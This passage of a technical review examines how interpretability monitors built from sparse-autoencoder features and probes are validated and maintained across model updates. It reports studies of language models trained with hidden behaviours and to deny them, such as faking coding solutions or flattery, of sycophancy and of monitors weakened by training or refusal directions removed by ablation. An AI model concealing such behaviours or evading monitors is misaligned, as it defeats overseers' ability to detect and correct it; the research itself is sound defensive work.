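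These results don't transfer directly to SAE latents. A pixel in the top left corner shows something different in every image, whereas a latent keeps the same direction across prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that this lets them average a latent's attribution over many tokens and prompts, which reduces the noise. The edge-detector comparison is still useful for language models, where a keyword search might play the same role. If the search flags the same cases as the monitor, the monitor's features may be tracking vocabulary.

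The same study includes a test closer to internal features. Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer, one at a time, while the network processed ordinary validation images. They kept the ten neurons that most increased the score for the trigger's target class and generated an image for each to show what it responded to. People then tried to use these images to pick the trigger from eight options. The images helped less than those generated for the target class's output neuron.

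The selection probably had little chance of finding the right neurons, because most of the validation images wouldn't have contained the trigger. A neuron that detected the trigger would usually have been at or near zero, so doubling its activation would have changed little. Attribution has the same problem without examples of the bad behaviour. Casper and colleagues caution that a method that does poorly on their benchmark isn't necessarily useless. On the other hand, planted triggers have unusually strong effects, so natural flaws may be harder to find.

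In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also tested classifiers that ignore the cue, which the trigger study did not. One of their cues was a hospital tag pasted onto hand X-rays of prepubescent children. When they added a cue to new images, the classifiers that had learned it switched to the associated class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for those that ignored it. The researchers then scored how closely each attribution map resembled a map of the tag alone, with 1 meaning identical.

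| Method | X-rays, tag used | X-rays, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag even in classifiers that ignored it. In the dog-breed task, the gradient map resembled the tag more closely when the classifier ignored the tag than when it used it. A team that saw only its own network's map could not have noticed this. The equivalent precaution for SAE latents is to run the same attribution on a model without the behaviour. Latents that score just as highly there aren't specific to the behaviour.

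Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a planted cue, participants who were not warned about possible cues did not conclusively reject it with any of the explanation methods. Among participants who were warned, only those using TCAV conclusively rejected it, with a median answer of 2. TCAV measures how much a network's output depends on concepts that a person defines.

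*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on that task. Both papers study image cues and neither tests SAE latents, so they don't establish how well attribution to internal features would work.

### Models with planted objectives

Language models with planted behaviours allow a more realistic test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or faking solutions to programming problems. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

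In some runs, the investigator could also see which SAE latents were most active on 50 general prompts, after another language model had filtered out the incoherent results. This helped little overall. The clearest exception was a type of model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the latents and 8 of 16 with them, because latents related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. With several other tools, it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

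In another case, the latents were relevant but the investigator drew the wrong conclusion. One of the latents for the model that faked programming solutions was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. In response, the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't check whether the model was writing the expected test answers directly into its code. A label can accurately name a topic and be a useful clue without coming close to describing the behaviour.

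This tests whether latents help an investigator form a hypothesis, which is only indirect evidence about detection. To test detection directly with the same models, a team could select latents on a model that learned a behaviour from example conversations, then test them on one that learned the same behaviour from documents describing it. Latents that reflect the style of the training material should do worse on the second model.

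The team should first check that the model shows the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models with criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and that of the control, Qwen3-14B, also had to be above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed. If a model rarely shows the behaviour, a monitor that doesn't flag it may be correct.

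*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing features as detectors. It planted three objectives in each of two models: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and inserting advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. It then trained an SAE for each objective on the part of the activations that a shared dictionary couldn't explain. Average activations were 5.2 to 21.8 times as high on answers that showed the objective as on matched controls. Suppressing the features reduced the rate at which the models expressed the objectives from 100% to zero.

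The matched controls stayed at zero throughout, so the suppression didn't create the behaviour. However, these controls couldn't have revealed damage to the models' other abilities. Suppressing the features only while a model read the prompt had no useful effect, even at four times the strength. The features therefore seem to matter while the model is writing, a stage that OpenAI's attribution procedure doesn't score.

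The objectives also have distinctive vocabularies, so a feature for the name "Lunaria Mousse" could produce much the same results as a feature for promoting it. Testing on answers that criticise the mousse or promote a different dessert would help distinguish the two features.

### Testing hand-labelled sets

Hand-labelled sets need the same tests, but the most informative test depends on how the team chose the features. If a person picked a feature because the examples that activate it most strongly showed coins, looking at more of those examples adds little. Checking weak activations and mixed cases, or ablating the feature, is more likely to expose a mistake. For an attribution-discovered feature, steering repeats much of what the attribution ranking already measured, so tests of what the feature represents are more informative.

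The maze channels that track the cheese passed some of these tests in the swapping experiments. They would still need a test on mazes where the agent can see the cheese but heads for the corner. The "Coin" feature in *Understanding RL Vision* would do badly in at least one mixed cell, where no coin is visible but the speed display is white.

One can use the same table to check a difference-of-means direction, or any set of latents picked by comparing two groups. In the insider-trading experiment, one could add prompts about legal trades, some that the model makes and some that it declines, to see whether the latents simply tracked trading.

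None of these tests shows that a person thought of every concept that matters. Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV detected reliance on the hospital tag when they tested for the tag. When they left it off the list, the scores for the remaining concepts didn't distinguish the classifier that used the tag from the one that ignored it. TCAV missed reliance on a blurred background even when they tested for it.

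The final test should use the monitor's combined score, because a set can fail even if every feature in it has an accurate label. Suppose a set has one latent for the coin and four for gold-coloured objects that usually appear near it. If the monitor adds the five readings with equal weight, the gold objects could raise an alarm without a coin. The four-way table would show this. The team could then reduce the weights of the four gold-object latents or drop them, but would need new mixed cases to test the revised set.

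## Does a validated feature set stay valid when the inputs or the model change?

A feature set passes its tests on one version of a model and one collection of inputs, but developers may then fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) or replace it, and users may send it inputs unlike the test cases. Suppose reviewers used to confirm 60% of a monitor's alarms and now confirm only 20%. If real cases have become rarer, the monitor may be working as well as before. Otherwise, the drop has three likely explanations, and each needs a different repair.

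| What changed | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The scores shifted | They still rank labelled cases as well as before, but the error rates at the old threshold are different | Set a new threshold |
| The concept moved to other features | The old features rank labelled cases worse, but a monitor refitted to the same layer ranks them well | Select features again |
| The model stopped relying on the concept | The features still detect the concept, but removing or swapping it changes fewer answers | Test reliance again and decide what an alarm should now mean |

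If every score rises by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same but the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold goes up. If harmless scores are normally distributed, a rise of half a standard deviation increases that rate from 1% to 3.4%.

A fixed set of labelled cases can reveal a change in the model, because the cases stay the same. If only the inputs in current use have changed, the scores on that set will not change, so the team also needs newly labelled cases from current use.

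### The same ranking at the wrong threshold

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, the versions that developers later fine-tune. Tsatsos then ran each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model: a chat model, and a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text written by a stronger reasoning model.

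The training prompts came from XSTest, a collection in which harmless and harmful requests share the same alarming words. On types of XSTest prompt that the probes hadn't seen, their AUROCs on the base models ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. Moving to a successor changed these AUROCs by between −0.011 and +0.027. The changes on OR-Bench, a collection by other researchers, were between −0.015 and +0.053.

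The probes' default threshold, an estimated probability of harm of one half, held up less well. At that threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. The ranking had hardly changed, so the scores of harmful requests had presumably risen too, and a higher threshold could have restored roughly the old error rates. Tsatsos hadn't calibrated the default threshold on any data, so these figures show that the scores shifted, but they don't show a calibrated threshold failing.

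Changing the inputs reduced performance more than changing the model did. On the same base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest requests caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench requests. Recalibrating the threshold would recover only part of this loss, because the AUROCs on OR-Bench were just 0.669 to 0.840. A classifier given the prompt text alone reached 0.640, slightly below the weakest probe.

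### Three levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring, according to how much of the original monitor may change. The first three stay at the same layer of the same model, and a team can try them in order:

1. Reuse the original direction unchanged.
2. Fit a new linear reader to labelled activations from the changed model.
3. Fit a nonlinear reader, such as a small neural network, to the same activations.

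If the original direction still ranks new cases well, the team can keep it and check the threshold. If only the refitted linear reader works, the layer still represents the concept linearly, but along a different direction. If only the nonlinear reader works, the team needs a nonlinear monitor or a different layer. If all three fail, the layer may no longer represent the concept, or the team may have too few examples to fit a reader.

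A monitor built on a set of features needs one more test between levels 1 and 2, in which the team refits the weights on the old features alone. If refitting restores the ranking, the features are still good and only their weights are out of date. If only a reader with access to the whole layer can restore the ranking, the team should select features again.

A concept can be present in a layer's activations even when no linear probe can detect it. Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1, equally often, and always match in images with a water background but always differ in images with a land background. Any weighted sum of the two has an AUROC of 0.5, yet their product is 1 for water and −1 for land. Fel and colleagues found a more complicated version of this in their bird classifier after they used an erasure method that equalises a layer's average activations for land and water. At that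 layer, the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

Their experiment on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, had a milder result. They trained OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Ordinary training on these pairs makes the model more likely to abandon its answer when a user objects, so they added a penalty for relying on a sycophancy direction. They computed this direction as the difference of means between replies in which the model gave in and those in which it held firm. During training, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe stayed perfect. This means that when the original direction was used to rank one reply of each kind, the error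 rate rose from 1.9% to 6.9%.

The figures come from one training run and 192 test replies, which the researchers wrote from ten templates. The replies that gave in used phrases such as "I stand corrected", and the others used phrases such as "I disagree". The refitted probe could have scored perfectly by detecting apologies, so we can't tell how well it would identify sycophancy in the model's own words. Training a model against a monitor can itself weaken the monitor, so ordinary fine-tuning might damage the original direction less.

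Measuring how far the concept's direction has turned is a poor substitute for these tests. In Tsatsos's models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, with no clear relation to the change in AUROC. Under distillation, directions built from unrelated labels, such as prompt length, turned by similar amounts. Fel and colleagues report that a harmfulness direction in a Mistral model turned by about 50° after training, while the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. A probe's score depends only on the activations along its own weights, so movement at right angles to those weights leaves it unchanged.

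### Readable but no longer used

None of these levels tests whether the model relies on the concept. When Fel and colleagues trained a whole image model with penalties for relying on the background, worst-group accuracy was at least 93%, compared with 51.6% without a penalty. The original direction still worked under several of the penalties, so a background monitor would pass at level 1 but keep raising alarms about images that the model now classifies mostly by the bird.

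The team can detect this by swapping the backgrounds again. If the swap used to change the model's answer for 40 of 100 birds and now changes it for three, the model rarely relies on the background, and the alarm is much less informative. Changing the threshold or choosing new background features would not help. The team can retire the alarm, or use it only to decide which cases need an ablation test.

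The opposite change is more dangerous. After fine-tuning, a résumé screener that had represented gender without using it might start to use it without any change in a gender monitor's readings. A team that repeated its reliance tests only when the readings looked odd would miss the change.

### How well SAE latents transfer

Researchers often train an SAE on a base model and then use it on fine-tuned versions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied an SAE trained on the GPT-4o base model to post-trained versions of it. Most of the evidence that this works comes from how well the SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations.

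Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested base SAEs on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from general text to chat conversations increased the share of variance left unexplained by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%, so the inputs again mattered more than the model. *Gemma Scope* (2024) also found that base SAEs did almost as well on chat models as SAEs trained on those models. It speculates that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds a few new ones. But Tsatsos cites earlier work in which a base SAE poorly reconstructed the activations of the chat version of the first Gemma 2B.

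Reconstruction can be good even when different latents are active in the base and chat models. Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, roughly 13% to 17% of all tokens. Of the latents active in either model on such a token, only 10% to 50% were active in both.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a similar contrast in Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, the activations at a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals. The similarity between the SAE's latent readings was only 0.557 at that layer, compared with 0.874 at an early layer. A team that checked only the raw activations would have concluded that almost nothing had changed. The drop is a reason to recheck a set of latents after fine-tuning, but Chopra didn't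 test any monitors, so it doesn't show that a monitor would have failed.

The selected features can change a great deal between a base model and its chat version. Galichin and colleagues ranked 65,536 latents in Gemma-2-2B by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in each model. The two top-64 lists shared only five latents, though that is still far more than the roughly 0.06 expected by chance.

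They then used each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing the approximation built from the chat list cut the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 100% to about 10%. Removing the one built from the base list cut it only to about 70%, so the base list had missed most of what controlled refusal in the chat model.

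This is probably close to a worst case, since refusal comes largely from the fine-tuning. The prompts were also formatted differently for the two models, which may explain some of the turnover. The lists came from activation differences, so we can't infer from them how much an attribution ranking would have changed.

Sometimes the dictionary needs updating as well. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) continued training Gemma Scope SAEs on chat conversations. The cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction was 0.86 with the original SAE and 0.98 with the updated one. But an updated latent may no longer fit its old label. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares models using a crosscoder, which avoids part of this problem by learning one dictionary for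 the base and fine-tuned models together.

### What each kind of set loses

A hand-labelled set comes with a definition, such as "a coin is visible", that doesn't depend on the network. After an update, the features may respond to something else or to nothing, but people can still use the definition to label new cases, measure how badly the features fail, and look for replacements.

Attribution selects features by their influence on an output. Running it again finds the features that matter to the current model, but these may represent a different concept. Suppose a team monitors a CoinRun agent with the features that most influence its value estimate, and these respond to the end wall. If the developers retrain the agent with coins in random places, a new attribution run might return coin features. A shortcut alarm that used these new features would go off when the agent pursued the intended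 goal.

A validated feature set can stop being valid on new inputs even if the model hasn't been retrained. In GPT-2, for example, none of the ten latents chosen for one group of names was dominant for any of eight other groups. If the model is retrained successfully, it may no longer produce any bad completions, which makes it impossible to repeat the attribution. The team then has to keep the old feature set in case the behaviour returns.

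It seems best to let people fix the definition and use attribution to propose features that might meet it. The procedure below does this.

### A maintenance procedure

1. Before deployment, save a labelled test set that includes mixed cases, in which the concept and its usual companion occur separately, and pairs of inputs for testing reliance. Save the monitor's scores on them, the SAE and all the settings used for selection.
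2. After each update, run the old monitor on this set without changing anything. Also run it on a fresh labelled sample from current use. Compare the AUROC and the error rates with the saved ones.
3. Record how each chosen latent has changed, separately for cases with and without the concept. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks two useful quantities through one fixed SAE: a latent's average activation and its firing rate, the share of examples on which it is active. If the average halves but the firing rate holds, the latent has probably just become weaker. If both collapse on cases with the concept, it has stopped detecting it.
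4. If the AUROC has fallen, refit the weights, then try levels 2 and 3.
5. Repeat the reliance tests, even if the AUROC has held.
6. Rerun the selection with the same SAE, target output and number of features, and record the overlap between the old and new sets. Have a person check the features that joined or left against the original definition.
7. Choose a set by comparing both on labelled cases, then reset the threshold on fresh harmless cases from current use and measure the error rates on others.

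The overlap between the top-ranked latents before and after an update needs a baseline, because rankings vary even when the model stays the same. If two runs on the old model with different examples shared 70 of their top 100 latents, an overlap of 65 after the update is little evidence of change, but an overlap of 20 is strong evidence. The old set may still work even when the overlap is low, because a network can have several features for one concept.

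The test set needs labels to be of much use. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) runs the same 115 neutral prompts through the model at every checkpoint and reads the activations with a frozen SAE. This is an easy way to see that the activations have changed, but neutral prompts alone can't show whether a monitor still separates real cases from harmless ones.

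Steps 2 and 3 take little computation, so a team can run them after every update. Selection takes more, but repeating it only when the old monitor's AUROC falls can miss new shortcuts. A model can learn a new shortcut without changing the old features, and the old monitor would then score just as well on the old test set. Only a new selection, on examples of the model's current mistakes, would have a chance of finding the new shortcut.
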